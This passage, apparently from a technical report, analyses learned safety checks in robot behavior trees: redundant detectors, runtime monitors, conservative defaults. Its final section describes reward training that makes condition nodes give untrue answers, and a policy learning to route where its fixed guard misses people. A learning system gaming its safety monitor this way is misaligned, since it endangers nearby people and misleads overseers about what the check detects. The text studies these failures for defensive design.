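| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss, if independent | Correlation |
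|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians at all distances | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% | 0.31 |
| All objects within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |

The miss rates are high partly because they are measured on single images, include distant and half-hidden objects, and treat a badly placed detection as a miss. Distance also inflates the first correlation, since both detectors do poorly on people far away. In the second row, which is more like the warehouse case, the lidar detector found most of the objects that the camera detector missed, but the two together still missed almost twice as many as they would have if their misses were independent. The study did not measure false alarms.

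Some causes of error affect both detectors whatever their design. If both training sets contain few crouching people, both detectors may miss a worker crouching at a low shelf. Poor light degrades every camera image, and a rack that blocks the camera's view also blocks a lidar mounted beside it. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that radar can keep measuring distances when sunlight blinds a camera, but that frozen or delayed data can undermine redundancy before the system combines the sensor data. If one process writes both detectors' results to the behavior tree's blackboard and then crashes, both conditions go stale together.

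### Capping vials in Liverpool

*Multimodal Behaviour Trees for Robotic Laboratory Task Automation* tests voting inside condition nodes. Fakhruldeen, Nambiar and colleagues at the University of Liverpool gave a robot arm two chemistry tasks. One is to pick up a screw cap, mount it on a vial and fasten it with repeated quarter turns. The other is to pick up a rack of vials, align it with a holder and insert it. A badly capped vial could expose people to toxic chemicals, so the dangerous error is a false Success, as it is for a permission guard.

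Each sensor has its own model. Three models check whether the cap sits properly on the vial. An image network (ResNet-18) classifies a photograph from the gripper's camera, a recurrent network (Bi-LSTM) classifies two seconds of force readings from the wrist, and a random forest classifies data from touch sensors on the fingers. The fastening check uses only force and touch, because people could not tell from the images whether a cap was tight. For the rack, VGG-19 networks classify colour and depth images, and another Bi-LSTM classifies force readings.

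The researchers first tested each model on recorded data. They then tested it in 50 trials on the robot, alternating between correct and deliberately faulty placements, and ran 50 trials of each combined check. The table shows accuracy.

| Check | Sensor | Recorded data | On the robot | Combined vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap mounted? | vision | 98.8% | 88% | 94% |
| | force | 95% | 96% | |
| | touch | 85.9% | 82% | |
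| Cap fastened? | force | 99% | 94% | 100% |
| | touch | 98.3% | 76% | |
| Rack aligned? | vision | 98% | 95% | 95% |
| | depth | 99% | 80% | |
| Rack inserted? | force | 95% or 99% (the study gives both) | 94% | 91% |
| | vision | 99% | 90% | |

Several models did much worse on the robot than on recorded data. Vision lost almost 11 points on the mounting check, where a cap close to the right position was hard to classify. Touch lost 22 points on the fastening check, mostly because it classified failed cappings as successful, which the researchers attribute to crossed or dirty threads. Multiplying error rates to estimate how often two models are wrong together magnifies these drops. If their errors were independent, force and touch would both be wrong on 0.017% of fastening checks on recorded data and 1.4% on the robot, about 85 times as often.

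Fakhruldeen and colleagues conclude that combining sensors improved the success rate by 11.7% for capping and 3.9% for the rack, but these gains are relative to the average sensor. Compared with the best single sensor, the vote was better on fastening, equal on alignment and slightly worse on the other two checks. The differences are small for 50 trials, since one trial changes the success rate by two percentage points. The 95% and 91% results must be approximate because neither corresponds to a whole number of trials out of 50.

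The voting formula helps to explain the results. Each sensor i has a manually chosen weight v_i, the weights add up to one, and s_i is 1 if its model reports success and 0 otherwise. As printed, the node returns Success if

(v_1 × s_1 + … + v_N × s_N) / N ≥ 0.5.

The division by N, the number of sensors, cannot be meant literally. With three sensors, the left side could never exceed one third, so the mounting check would always fail.

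Without the division, if one of two sensors has a weight above 0.5, that sensor decides alone. If both weights are exactly 0.5, either sensor can declare success, which is the most permissive rule for this kind of check. With three sensors, any two that agree decide the result if every weight is below 0.5.

The study does not list the weights, but with equal weights, the fastening check would have accepted every false success from the touch model. The score of 100% therefore suggests that force had the larger weight and determined the result alone. In that case, the rise from 94% to 100% came from a different set of trials, not from combining sensors. A force model with a true accuracy of 98%, a figure the study also mentions, would get all 50 trials right about 36% of the time.

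Requiring both sensors to agree that the cap is tight would guard better against loose caps. For example, if the force check passes 10% of loose caps and the touch check passes 40%, independently, then 46% get through when either check is enough and 4% when both are required. A false Failure only makes the robot give the cap another quarter turn, until it reaches its limit on attempts.

The robot completed the full task in 22 of 25 capping runs and 23 of 25 rack runs. One capping run failed because the robot reached that limit. In the other two failed capping runs, the tree returned success although the vial was not sealed.

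### A laser scanner as the second check

The second check does not have to be a trained model. Industrial vehicles often carry a safety-rated laser scanner, which sweeps a beam across a plane, measures distances from the reflections and signals when anything enters a preset protective zone. In the alarm guard, the scanner supplies one more hazard condition:

`Fallback[ Sequence[ Fallback[ PersonNear?, ZoneOccupied? ], Stop ], Drive ]`

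The scanner has no training set, so rare postures and unfamiliar uniforms do not affect it the way they affect a learned detector. It also supplies its own light, so it works in the dark. It responds to any object, including a reversing forklift that a person detector would ignore.

The scanner's misses have different causes from the learned detector's. It misses glass doors, and if mounted near the floor, it may also miss a load that hangs above its scanning plane. Its safety rating mainly covers faults in the device, such as a failed component, and does not guarantee that every hazard will cross that plane. The scanner also cannot distinguish a person from a pallet, so a large protective zone would stop the robot constantly in narrow aisles. A sensible design would give the scanner a zone just long enough for braking and use the learned detector at longer range.

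Engineers can also connect the scanner directly to the brakes. The robot then stops even if the tree is ticking a charging branch instead of the guard, or if the process that writes to the blackboard has crashed. Even an accurate condition node cannot guarantee a stop in these cases.

### Monitors that watch the detector

A second check can also estimate whether the first detector is likely to be wrong. Low confidence is a weak signal of error because, as Yatbaz and colleagues note, a missed object may leave no candidate detection. Many monitors instead measure how much an image differs from the training data, on the assumption that detectors fail on unfamiliar inputs.

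*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested this assumption with the detector YOLOv8 on everyday photographs of people. Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people. Three standard monitors for unfamiliar inputs then screened the images, with cut-offs set to reject 5% of those in which the detector had found everyone. In the images they accepted, the detector found 65.1% to 65.5% of the people. The monitors were barely better than guessing because most misses occurred in ordinary images.

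The paper's own monitor is trained on labelled examples of the detector's mistakes. It compares the detector's internal activations with the output of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, for the same image, and rejects the image if the two do not match. Among accepted images, the detector found 84.5% of the people. Part of the advantage over the standard monitors comes from the labels, which those monitors did not use. With a simpler monitor, trained on the same labels but using only DINO's output, the figure was 69.1%.

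The improvement was smaller in rain, snow and fog, where the share of people found rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. On photographs similar to the training data, the detector still missed 15.5% of people in images that the monitor had accepted. The 5% rate of false rejections is also high for a moving robot, since at ten images a second it amounts to one every two seconds.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies such monitors to aircraft landing, distinguishes between a monitor's safety gain, the hazard that remains, and the availability lost by using it. This distinction is more useful than a single accuracy figure because a monitor can greatly improve safety and still leave a guard with too many misses.

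A monitor can also check whether the detector's output makes sense over time. In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a monitor called FAME tracks objects and raises an alarm if, for example, a nearby pedestrian vanishes without leaving the area. It caught 29 of 31 silent perception failures and raised no false alarms in 100 normal runs. Because the test included only 31 failures, the true miss rate could be as high as 19% at 95% confidence. The vanishing-pedestrian rule also cannot help with someone the detector never finds.

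### Combining confidences

Binary conditions discard information when a tree combines them. If two clearance checks have a cut-off of 0.8 and confidences of 0.8 and 0.9, both return Success and the Sequence lets the robot drive. If the two properties are independent, the chance that both hold is 0.72, which is below the cut-off.

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) presents an early method for keeping the probabilities. An engineer first proves that a system is safe under certain assumptions, such as a limit on sensor noise. The engineer then builds a calibrated monitor for each assumption and combines the monitors' outputs according to how the proof uses the assumptions. If the proof needs two assumptions to hold, the simplest combination is the product of their monitors' outputs.

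The test systems were a car climbing a hill and an underwater vehicle following a pipeline, each with two monitors. The car's monitors had AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.67 for predicting whether it would stay safe, and the product of their outputs had an AUROC of 0.78. The underwater vehicle's monitors had AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.66, and the product had 0.82. In both systems the product was still overconfident, overstating the chance of safety by about 0.18 in its worst confidence range.

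The method treats failures of the assumptions as independent once the combined confidence is known. Ruchkin and colleagues note that this may not be conservative when the failures share a cause. For example, a correlation of 0.3 between the misses of the two redundant detectors above lowers the chance that at least one finds the person from 99.75% to about 98.3%.

### Who checks the monitor?

A learned monitor also misses some errors, so adding one may seem only to move the problem. A second monitor that checks the first would have the same weakness, as would any monitor added after it.

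An imperfect second check can still be useful if it fails on different cases from the first. If a detector misses 5% of hazards, adding a monitor that independently misses 40% lowers the guard's miss rate to 2%. A monitor that misses only 5%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.9 with the detector's, lowers it only to 4.5%. This favours the laser scanner over a second network on the same camera, even if the network performs better when each is tested alone.

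A system can also treat the monitor's output as uncertain. *A Decision Tree-based Monitoring and Recovery Framework for Autonomous Robots* (Peddi and Bezzo, 2023) describes a classifier trained to identify which fault is affecting a ground robot. The system then picks a correction predicted to avoid obstacles under both the identified fault and any others that produced similar measurements in training. The robot can then stay safe even if the classifier picks the wrong fault, but it loses this protection if the true fault is not among those considered.

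The reply to the regress still needs evidence that the checks fail independently, and gathering it takes a lot of testing. If the target is at most one miss in 1,000 encounters, then by the formulas of Gottschalk and colleagues, two independent checks would each need only about 117 test encounters without a miss to show at 95% confidence that the pair meets the target. Testing the pair directly would take about 3,000. But showing that the correlation between their failures is low enough to justify testing them separately also takes roughly 3,000, so an engineer might as well test the combined guard directly, with dark aisles, crouching workers and blocked views in realistic proportions.

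## Conservative defaults when perception is uncertain

Redundant checks can disagree, and a single check may have no usable result because the data are missing, stale, late or ambiguous. PersonNear? still has to return Success or Failure on every tick. A conservative default is the answer a designer chooses for these cases so that, if it is wrong, the error is the safer one. For the warehouse robot, this is usually the answer that makes it stop.

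### The "not known" state

The permission guard PathConfirmedClear? is meant to let the robot drive only after confirming that the path is clear. It is more conservative than the alarm guard PersonNear? only if the perception software can report a third state, "not known", and PathConfirmedClear? counts it as not clear. If PathConfirmedClear? is just an inverted PersonNear?, a disconnected camera counts as a clear path, and the robot drives.

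| Perception reports | Alarm guard | Permission guard with an inverted PersonNear? | Permission guard with a separate clear state |
|---|---|---|---|
| person found | Stop runs | Stop runs | Stop runs |
| path clear | Drive runs | Drive runs | Drive runs |
| not known | **Drive runs** | **Drive runs** | Stop runs |

An alarm guard can be as cautious as a permission guard if its condition becomes PersonNotRuledOut? and returns Success for "not known". The permission guard still has a practical advantage, because programmers often initialize a flag to false and change it only when data arrive. False means no warning in an alarm guard, as with the battery flag in the PyTrees tutorials, but in a permission guard it keeps the robot from driving. If a programmer forgets a case, the permission guard therefore leaves the robot standing still, which someone will soon notice.

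Disagreement between two detectors also belongs under "not known". The earlier camera and lidar detectors each miss 5% of people and raise a false alarm on 1% of empty trips. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 9.5% of trips with a person in the way and on 2% of empty trips. If one trip in 20 has a person in the way, about 20% of disagreements involve a person. Treating the path as clear when the detectors disagree would be unsafe, even if one has a better record.

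### Age limits and visibility

The designer has to decide when a result stops being usable. Suppose the detector correctly reports that nobody is within 4 metres, and someone then walks towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second. The result remains usable for at most

(clear distance − braking distance − distance the person walks during braking) / closing speed.

At 1.5 metres per second, the robot needs 1.2 metres to stop. If it brakes evenly, this takes 1.6 seconds, during which the person walks 2.4 metres. The age limit for a detection result is therefore (4 − 1.2 − 2.4) / 3, or about 0.13 seconds. A detector that writes twice a second cannot meet this limit, because its results can be half a second old. Results that old would be recent enough if the robot drove no faster than about 1.2 metres per second.

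Existing robot software includes such limits. Nav2, a navigation package for ROS, has a Collision Monitor that can slow or stop a robot when sensors detect obstacles nearby. ROS's *Class CollisionMonitor* defines its source_timeout setting as the longest interval in which sensor data count as valid. Nav2's *Using Collision Monitor* sets it to 5 seconds in a sample configuration for a simulated robot. The warehouse robot would travel 7.5 metres in that time, so a freshness check with the same value would give people little protection.

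A tree with binary conditions can represent "not known" by splitting the question into several conditions:

`Fallback[ Sequence[ ResultFresh?, ViewOpen?, PathConfirmedClear?, Drive ], Stop ]`

ResultFresh? compares the age of the latest result with the limit. ViewOpen? checks whether the camera can see all the floor the robot needs for braking, for instance by using lidar to detect a stack of pallets blocking the line of sight. Drive runs only if all three conditions return Success. The log then also records whether the robot stopped for a person, an old result or a blocked view.

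A result's age has to count from when the camera took the image. If the detector stamps each result with the time it writes it, a frozen camera image passes the check indefinitely, because the detector keeps producing new results from that image. Late results need no separate rule, because the guard can use the previous result until it reaches the age limit, after which ResultFresh? returns Failure.

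### Looking again

Stopping at once may be unnecessary if another image would settle the question. An action can collect that image and return Running while it works, which a condition cannot do:

`Fallback[ Sequence[ Fallback[ ResultKnown?, Timeout[ LookAgain ] ], PathConfirmedClear?, Drive ], Stop ]`

Here ResultKnown? combines the freshness and visibility checks and also returns Failure if the score is unclear. Suppose a rack blocks the view and the timeout is three seconds.

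1. ResultKnown? returns Failure, so the inner Fallback ticks the timeout, which ticks LookAgain.
2. LookAgain turns the camera and returns Running. The nodes above it return Running too, and the tree ticks neither Drive nor Stop.
3. If the new view settles the question, the next tick passes ResultKnown? and reaches PathConfirmedClear?, which decides between Drive and Stop.
4. If the question is still open after three seconds, the timeout returns Failure. The Sequence fails, and the root ticks Stop.

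Stop does not run while LookAgain is running, so LookAgain has to brake the robot itself. Otherwise the robot may keep moving at its last commanded speed for three seconds.

Sprague and colleagues describe a decorator of this kind for their underwater vehicle. It ticks its child for up to ten seconds, then returns Failure without ticking the child. The designer must still decide when the timer restarts. If it never restarts, the robot gets only one chance to look again in its working day. If it restarts whenever ResultKnown? returns Success for a single tick, a flickering result can keep the robot looking for minutes without reaching Stop. Requiring a second or two of steady results before a restart avoids both problems.

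### Belief Behavior Trees

Condition nodes in behavior trees usually return only Success or Failure. *Task Planning with Belief Behavior Trees* (Safronov, Colledanchise and Natale, 2020) allows a condition to be true, false or unknown, and a node whose condition is unknown returns Running. In *Ternary Logic Encodings of Temporal Behavior Trees with Application to Control Synthesis* (2026), nodes have three statuses, but conditions still return only Success or Failure.

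An ordinary Sequence or Fallback would handle the extra status badly. If PathConfirmedClear? returned Running, the permission guard would tick neither Drive nor Stop. Safronov and colleagues therefore use another control node, the Skipper, which ticks its next child when the current one returns Running and otherwise returns the child's Success or Failure. If a Skipper's first child is a condition and its second is a perception action, the robot looks only when the condition's answer is unknown.

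The method's main purpose is to build trees automatically. The planner works with a belief state, which lists possible states of the world and the probability of each. In each state, every condition is true, false or unknown, so only whole states and the outcomes of actions have probabilities, not individual conditions. To simulate a tick, the planner follows every possible state through the tree. At a Sequence, for example, only the states in which the first child succeeded go on to the second child. The chance that the tree succeeds is the total probability of the states in which the root returns Success.

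The planner starts with the goal condition and repeats three steps until this chance reaches a target.

1. It simulates the current tree and finds the unmet condition most likely to be holding it up.
2. If that condition is unknown, it inserts a perception action under a Skipper. If the condition is false, it inserts an action under a Fallback to make it true.
3. It simulates the new tree and calculates the chance of success again.

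Safronov and colleagues demonstrated this on R1, a humanoid robot that had to find a soda can with a target probability of 0.9. The planner started without information on whether the can was in view, so it added a detection action and, because detection needs good light, an action to turn on the light. The chance of success was then 0.5. Adding a search of two tables raised it to 0.875, and a second search raised it to about 0.97. These figures fit a search that succeeds 75% of the time, but the paper's list of actions gives 80%, at which one search would have reached the target.

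In the test on the real robot, the researchers hid the can during the first search. The robot turned on the light, searched again and found the can. The generated tree can therefore run with an off-the-shelf object detector, but the paper reports no error rates and doesn't say where the input probabilities come from. The model also has no outcome in which the detector is wrong. Detection changes "unknown" to "seen" or "not seen", and the tree treats either result as true.

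This design would need some changes to work for a guard. The planner inserts latched actions, which do not run again once they have finished but keep returning their last status. That suits a search for a can, but a latched look down the aisle would keep permitting the robot to drive after someone had stepped in. The idea that an action can make a condition unknown is more useful for guards. After a grasp, a robot without touch sensors cannot reliably tell whether it holds the object until it looks. Similarly, turning into a new aisle should reset the status of the warehouse robot's path to "not known".

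### Later work on uncertain conditions

Later research has mostly used uncertainty to choose better plans. *Active Inference and Behavior Trees for Reactive Action Planning and Execution in Robotics* (Pezzato, Corbato and colleagues, 2023) combines behavior trees with active inference, which treats perception and action as parts of one minimization problem. The method can start from a partly observed state.

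*Planning under Uncertainty from Behaviour Trees* (2025) describes a method for changing when the actions in a hand-designed behavior tree run. CONVINCE's *REFINE-PLAN Tutorial* explains the method with a simulated robot that searches a house for bread. The software first reads the possible states from the tree's conditions and blackboard. The bread's status at each place can be present, absent or unknown. The robot then tries random actions in simulation, and the software uses the recordings to learn one statistical model of each action's effects and another of its cost. It uses these models to build a Markov decision process, a standard model for choosing actions with uncertain results, then solves it and converts the solution back into a behavior tree.

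The bread is on the dining table 50% of the time, on the side table 30%, in the fridge 10%, and on the kitchen table 10%. The original tree checks the dining table last, so it needs 3.2 checks on average. Checking the most likely places first reduces the average to 1.8. The published experiments also measure completion time in navigation and search tasks. The same approach could weigh another look against the risk of a collision, but only if the simulator's detector makes the same mistakes as the real one.

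"Uncertainty" can also mean what designers do not know before a mission, such as the sharp rocks that damaged the wheels of NASA's Curiosity rover on Mars. *Towards Adaptable and Uncertainty-aware Behavior Trees* (Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues, 2025) addresses this kind of uncertainty with placeholders in the tree, where engineers can add new behaviors during the mission, each with a condition for using it. Those conditions still return Success or Failure, and if a terrain classifier mistakes rock for sand, the rover selects the fast sand behavior.

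*Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* (Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the same group, reviewed 31 studies of adaptation with behavior trees. It found no explicit evidence on whether ordinary trees or any of the proposed enhancements can adequately handle conflicting, inaccurate or unavailable sensor data. The researchers stress that this does not prove that trees cannot do so. In their questionnaire of 46 practitioners, 78.6% of the answers about perception and actuation favored modules outside the tree, alone or together with changes to the tree. On this view, the perception software should detect unreliable results, and the tree should decide how the robot responds.

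*When to Make a Decision* (2026) proposes a similar division for a household robot. The robot would combine the uncertainty of a neural network's output with uncertainty about the space and the task. A behavior tree would use the total to decide whether the robot should look from a better position or ask the user. So far this is a research plan without results.

### Confident misses

These defaults don't help if the detector is wrong and nothing indicates that it is unsure. In the earlier trace, the person's scores were between 0.22 and 0.44 before it was too late to brake. If the designer had treated scores from 0.2 to 0.5 as "not known", the permission guard would have stopped the robot in time. But if the score had been 0.02, with a recent image and an open view, ResultFresh?, ViewOpen? and PathConfirmedClear? would all have returned Success.

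The benefit of a conservative default therefore depends on what share of a guard's misses come from results it can recognize as uncertain. Suppose a guard misses 1% of encounters, and in six out of ten of these the result is stale, blocked or ambiguous. A default that catches all of these lowers the miss rate to 0.4%, and no age limit or timeout will lower it further. The share can also change with conditions. In Ferdous's test of food photographs in severe low light, accuracy collapsed while confidence hardly changed, so a guard would have treated most of the errors as known answers.

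The forum post *Detecting execution collapse before hard E-stop*, which presents a monitoring tool for ROS robots, points out that a timeout detects when messages stop, but not when a robot's movement no longer matches the commands it is still receiving. An age limit on perception results has the same weakness, because a recent result can still be wrong.

### When stopping is not safe

A conservative default also needs a response that is safe when perception is poor. Braking suits the warehouse robot because it is slow, stable when stationary and able to stop without a camera. For other machines, stopping can itself be hazardous.

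A car that stops in a live lane may be hit from behind. Pulling over avoids this but requires knowing that the side of the road is free, and the Cruise collision shows what can happen when a car pulls over on a wrong answer. The choice depends partly on which directions the car can still perceive:

`Fallback[ Sequence[ PathConfirmedClear?, Drive ], Sequence[ RoadsideConfirmedClear?, PullOver ], StopInLane ]`

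StopInLane comes last because it needs the least information, even though it may be more dangerous than a successful pull-over. Because of that danger, a "not known" result should not automatically trigger a stop. For example, if a needless stop on a motorway is a tenth as harmful as a missed hazard, the car minimizes expected harm by stopping only when the probability of a hazard is above about 9%.

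A drone falls if its motors stop. It can hover, but hovering drains the battery and may depend on the same camera that has become unreliable. Landing requires clear ground below. One practitioner in the survey by Rostamnia and colleagues describes a similar problem with a robot low on battery. If the robot cannot get back to its charger, it has to lie down, "because collapsing is not acceptable".

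When a robot arm stops while holding a load, locking the joints and keeping the gripper closed is usually safe, but cutting all power may drop the load. Even with the joints locked, stopping does not help someone whose hand is trapped under the load, or stop a liquid that the arm has already begun to pour.

The underwater vehicle described by Sprague and colleagues aborts its mission in open water by dropping a weight and rising to the surface. They note that a vehicle under ice needs more complex responses because it cannot surface. A ship overhead creates the same problem. In their example, the vehicle begins submerged near its launch ship, and the tree checks for leaks before it checks the distance to the ship, so a leak at that point would send the vehicle up before it had moved clear of the hull. Moving sideways first would avoid this but keep a leaking vehicle under water for longer.

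Their abort is also latched, so the vehicle keeps rising even if the leak stops as the pressure falls. Latching makes sense for a leak sensor that rarely gives false alarms. But if a learned condition ran at ten ticks a second and had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on each tick, a latched abort would end the average mission after about ten seconds.

### Needless stops and overrides

A default that stops the robot whenever perception is uncertain may stop it very often. If the warehouse robot's path is "not known" for 2% of the time, in one-second spells, the robot stops 72 times an hour. At five seconds per stop, including braking and getting back up to speed, it loses six minutes an hour, or a tenth of its working time. Critics of cautious defaults argue that people will not tolerate this and will bypass the guard.

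Even rare overrides can cancel the benefit. Suppose that treating "not known" as not clear halves the encounter miss rate from 1% to 0.5%. If operators switch the guard off during a share s of encounters, and nobody else stops the robot, the miss rate becomes

s + (1 − s) × 0.5%.

It is back at 1% when s is only about 0.5%, or one encounter in 200. An operator who overrides the guard may be watching the robot closely, which would make the result less severe.

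The evidence that this happens with robots is mostly anecdotal. In *nav2 collision monitor how to recover after stop*, Michael asks how to get his robot moving again after Nav2's Collision Monitor has stopped it in front of a stationary obstacle. The only way he had found was to bypass the monitor by sending speed commands directly to the robot. *Detecting execution collapse before hard E-stop* lists manual recovery, interrupted production, unstable loads and mechanical wear as possible consequences of frequent hard stops, but gives no measurements. The best-documented case is Uber's, where the developers themselves weakened the guard by adding a one-second delay before emergency braking because of false alarms.

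Part of the remedy is an approved way out of a stop. Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node* describes a timeout after which the monitor no longer sends its stop command, so that another system can move the robot away from the obstacle. The warehouse robot might be allowed to reverse slowly while a rear sensor confirms that the way is clear.

Stops also become rarer if the robot slows down first. The Collision Monitor already supports graded responses to obstacles. According to ROS, one zone around the robot can stop it and another can reduce its speed by a set percentage. A further mode adjusts the speed so that a collision always remains at least a chosen number of seconds away. If several zones apply at once, the strictest response wins. In a behavior tree, "not known" can have its own action:

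`Fallback[ Sequence[ PathConfirmedClear?, Drive ], Sequence[ NoPersonFound?, DriveSlowly ], Stop ]`

NoPersonFound? returns Success unless the detector has found someone. The robot therefore drives normally when the path is clear, slows down when the detector is uncertain, and stops when it detects a person. If each slowdown adds one second, the 72 uncertain spells add just over a minute of delay per hour instead of six minutes.

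Slowing down also keeps old results usable for longer. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot needs only about 13 centimetres to stop. By the earlier formula, a result showing 4 clear metres then remains usable for about 1.5 seconds instead of 0.13, and many spells of uncertainty would end within that time. The robot can also rely on a short-range laser scanner at this speed, since a protective zone of half a metre leaves room to brake for a person standing in the aisle.

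The slow mode needs a time limit too. With a dirty lens, the path could remain "not known" all day while the robot drove slowly through the warehouse, unable to detect anyone with its camera. A timeout around DriveSlowly would return Failure after, for example, 20 seconds, and the root would then tick Stop. Replacing Stop with a subtree that stops the robot and calls an operator would get the lens cleaned.

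## What reward training does to learned conditions

Thresholds, redundant checks and conservative defaults all rely on error rates measured beforehand. Reinforcement learning can change these rates in two ways. If engineers train a condition on task reward, its output can stop matching the check its name describes. If they train only the policy in Drive and leave the guard fixed, the policy may come to favour situations in which the guard misses hazards.

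### Training the condition itself

In *Lightweight and Faithful Visual Condition Checking in Behavior Trees*, Moon and Cohen trained condition nodes with reward and measured how far the nodes' answers drifted. They wanted to replace a slow vision-language model with a small network that answers the same questions. The figures below come from the first version of the work, presented at a 2026 AAAI workshop.

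A designer writes each tree by hand and phrases its conditions as questions, such as "Does moving RIGHT lead to a non-hole tile?" One network with 6.6 million parameters is used for all the questions in a tree. It takes the current image and a question and outputs the probabilities of Success and Failure. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini supplied 1,000 or 10,000 labels per task for each training run, at a total cost of about $97.

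The seven tasks are all games. Three involve numbers or cards: moving a marker to a target on a number line, playing blackjack, and building a sum that equals 12. Two use FrozenLake, in which the player crosses a small or large grid of ice to a goal without falling into a hole. In the last two, the player must go to a named object or pick it up.

Training has two stages. The network first learns to imitate the labels. Reward training then works as follows.

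1. At each step, the tree runs from the root to an action. Each condition on the way returns an answer drawn at random according to the network's probabilities.
2. The training algorithm estimates the advantage A_t, which is how much better the action at step t turned out than expected.
3. It changes the network's parameters in the direction

Σ_t Σ_i A_t × ∇ log q(y_t,i | image_t, question_i),

where y_t,i is the i-th answer at step t and q is the probability that the network gave it. If A_t is positive, every answer given at that step becomes more likely. If A_t is negative, every one becomes less likely. Nothing in the expression depends on whether the answers were true.

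Moon and Cohen add a second loss at every update to preserve the conditions' meaning. This loss penalizes disagreement with the labels, and a coefficient λ sets its weight. The table shows averages over the seven tasks.

| Training | Task success | Agreement with GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4.1-mini answers) | 84.9% | 100% by definition |
| Imitation only | 59.8% | 90.4% |
| Reward only | 47.3% | 67.5% |
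| Imitation, then reward | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| Imitation, then reward and labels, λ = 0.1 | 79.9% | 89.5% |
| Imitation, then reward and labels, λ = 1 | 78.0% | 91.9% |

Reward training after imitation made the trees much more successful, but their conditions agreed less with the labels, especially in some of the games. On the small FrozenLake grid, success rose from 65.5% to 95.0% and agreement fell from 91.5% to 77.4%. A network trained on reward alone reached 97.8% success and 73.1% agreement there, but it had never seen the labels, so its conditions had no learned meaning to lose. In the two object tasks, however, agreement did not fall, even though success at picking up objects doubled from 35.5% to 71.0%.

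### How a tree succeeds with wrong answers

The FrozenLake tree has two conditions for each direction. Its first two branches are:

`Fallback[ Sequence[ RightNotHole?, RightOnPath?, MoveRight ], Sequence[ DownNotHole?, DownOnPath?, MoveDown ], … ]`

Suppose the tile to the right is solid ice but leads to a dead end, and the way to the goal is down. If the network classifies the tiles correctly, RightNotHole? returns Success, RightOnPath? returns Failure, both conditions for moving down return Success, and the tree selects MoveDown. If the network mistakes the right-hand tile for a hole, RightNotHole? returns Failure and the tree skips RightOnPath?, but both conditions for moving down still return Success and the tree still selects MoveDown. The action and the reward are the same in both cases, so reward training does not correct the mistake.

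Reward training can also leave a dangerous error uncorrected. If RightNotHole? returned Success for every tile, the player would still be safe as long as RightOnPath? returned Failure for every hole. The tree could win every game even though its hole check never detected a hole. Moon and Cohen designed their conditions so that engineers can reuse them in other trees, but if they reused this check without RightOnPath?, it would miss every hole. Similarly, if engineers trained the warehouse robot's camera and lidar conditions on a shared reward, one could stop detecting people while the other continued to detect them.

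In blackjack, reward training can even favour false answers. The tree draws another card with 17 or 18 against a strong dealer card, where standard strategy is usually to stop. Training cannot change the tree, so it can improve on this rule only by making a condition return a wrong answer, for instance that a hand of 18 is "19 or 20". The tree won 44.0% of games with the network trained on reward alone, which had 58.5% agreement, and 36.8% with GPT-4.1-mini's answers. The paper does not break down the disagreements by question, and with a few hundred games, luck may explain part of the difference in win rate.

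A guard would be especially vulnerable to this. If the warehouse robot's reward counted only deliveries, every correct stop for a person would lower it, so the highest-scoring version of PersonNear? would always return Failure.

The agreement figures are limited evidence about safety because they measure agreement with another model, which can itself be wrong. In FrozenLake, GPT-4.1-mini received the whole grid as text and the last four moves, while the small network received only one image. Some disagreement was unavoidable, since the path question depends partly on recent moves. But the network also lacked this information after imitation alone, and it still reached 91.5% on the small grid, so the missing information does not explain the later fall. The networks may also have encountered different situations, because different answers lead to different moves.

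Moon and Cohen do not report misses and false alarms separately. On the small grid, a fall into a hole ends the game, and 97.8% of games succeeded, so at most 2.2% can have ended in a fall. Most of the disagreements must therefore have been harmless in that game. None of the tasks tests a guard that protects people.

The label loss corrected much of the drift. On the small grid, a λ of 0.1 raised agreement from 77.4% to 88.6% without reducing success. For a safety guard, the larger λ seems better, since it gave higher average agreement than imitation alone and lowered success by only about two points compared with 0.1. Leaving the guard out of reward training is safer still, but that requires a separate network for the guard, because in Moon and Cohen's design an update for one question can change the answers to all the others.

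*Differentiable Synthesis of Behavior Tree Architectures and Execution Nodes* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that generates both a tree's structure and its execution nodes from reward alone, without starting from hand-written conditions. If a condition in such a tree seems to act as a guard, engineers would have to work out after training what it detects, because nobody specified that beforehand.

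### Two routes past a fixed guard

Now suppose the guard is fixed and reinforcement learning changes only the policy in Drive. The robot can take either of two routes, and each trip meets one person. The policy loses 10 points whenever the guard stops the robot. On route A, the detector finds the person 95% of the time. Route B has poor lighting, so the detector finds the person only 60% of the time, and the route is longer, which costs 2 extra points. The expected costs are

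route A: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 points,

route B: 0.60 × 10 + 2 = 8 points.

When a policy trained to minimize cost takes route B, the guard's miss rate rises from 5% to 40%, even though the detector has not changed. The policy does not need to represent the detector or its errors. It only has to learn that route B has a lower cost.

If every miss leads to a collision and a collision costs C points, the costs become 9.5 + 0.05 × C and 8 + 0.40 × C. Route A is then cheaper when C is above about 4.3. More generally, the penalty must exceed

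cost of a stop − extra cost of route B / difference in detection rates = 10 − 2 / 0.35 ≈ 4.3.

If route B were no longer than route A, the penalty would have to exceed 10 points, the full cost of a stop.

This condition is harder to meet than it looks, because people usually step aside and most misses do not end in a collision. If only one miss in 100 ends in a collision, the penalty has to be above about 430 points. The policy also has to experience collisions to learn from them. After about 50 trips on each route, the average difference of 1.5 points would already be about twice its standard error, but there is about an 80% chance that the 50 trips on route B would include no collisions. Training could therefore settle on route B before the penalty had any effect.

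The example requires that stops reduce the policy's reward and that the detection rate differ between the two routes. If the detector missed 5% of people everywhere, changing routes would not avoid any stops. The policy must also try both routes often enough to learn the difference. Finally, the expected penalty for misses must be smaller than the reward gained by avoiding stops. This is likely if the training software uses the same detector to count near misses, because a near miss then goes unpenalized whenever the detector fails.

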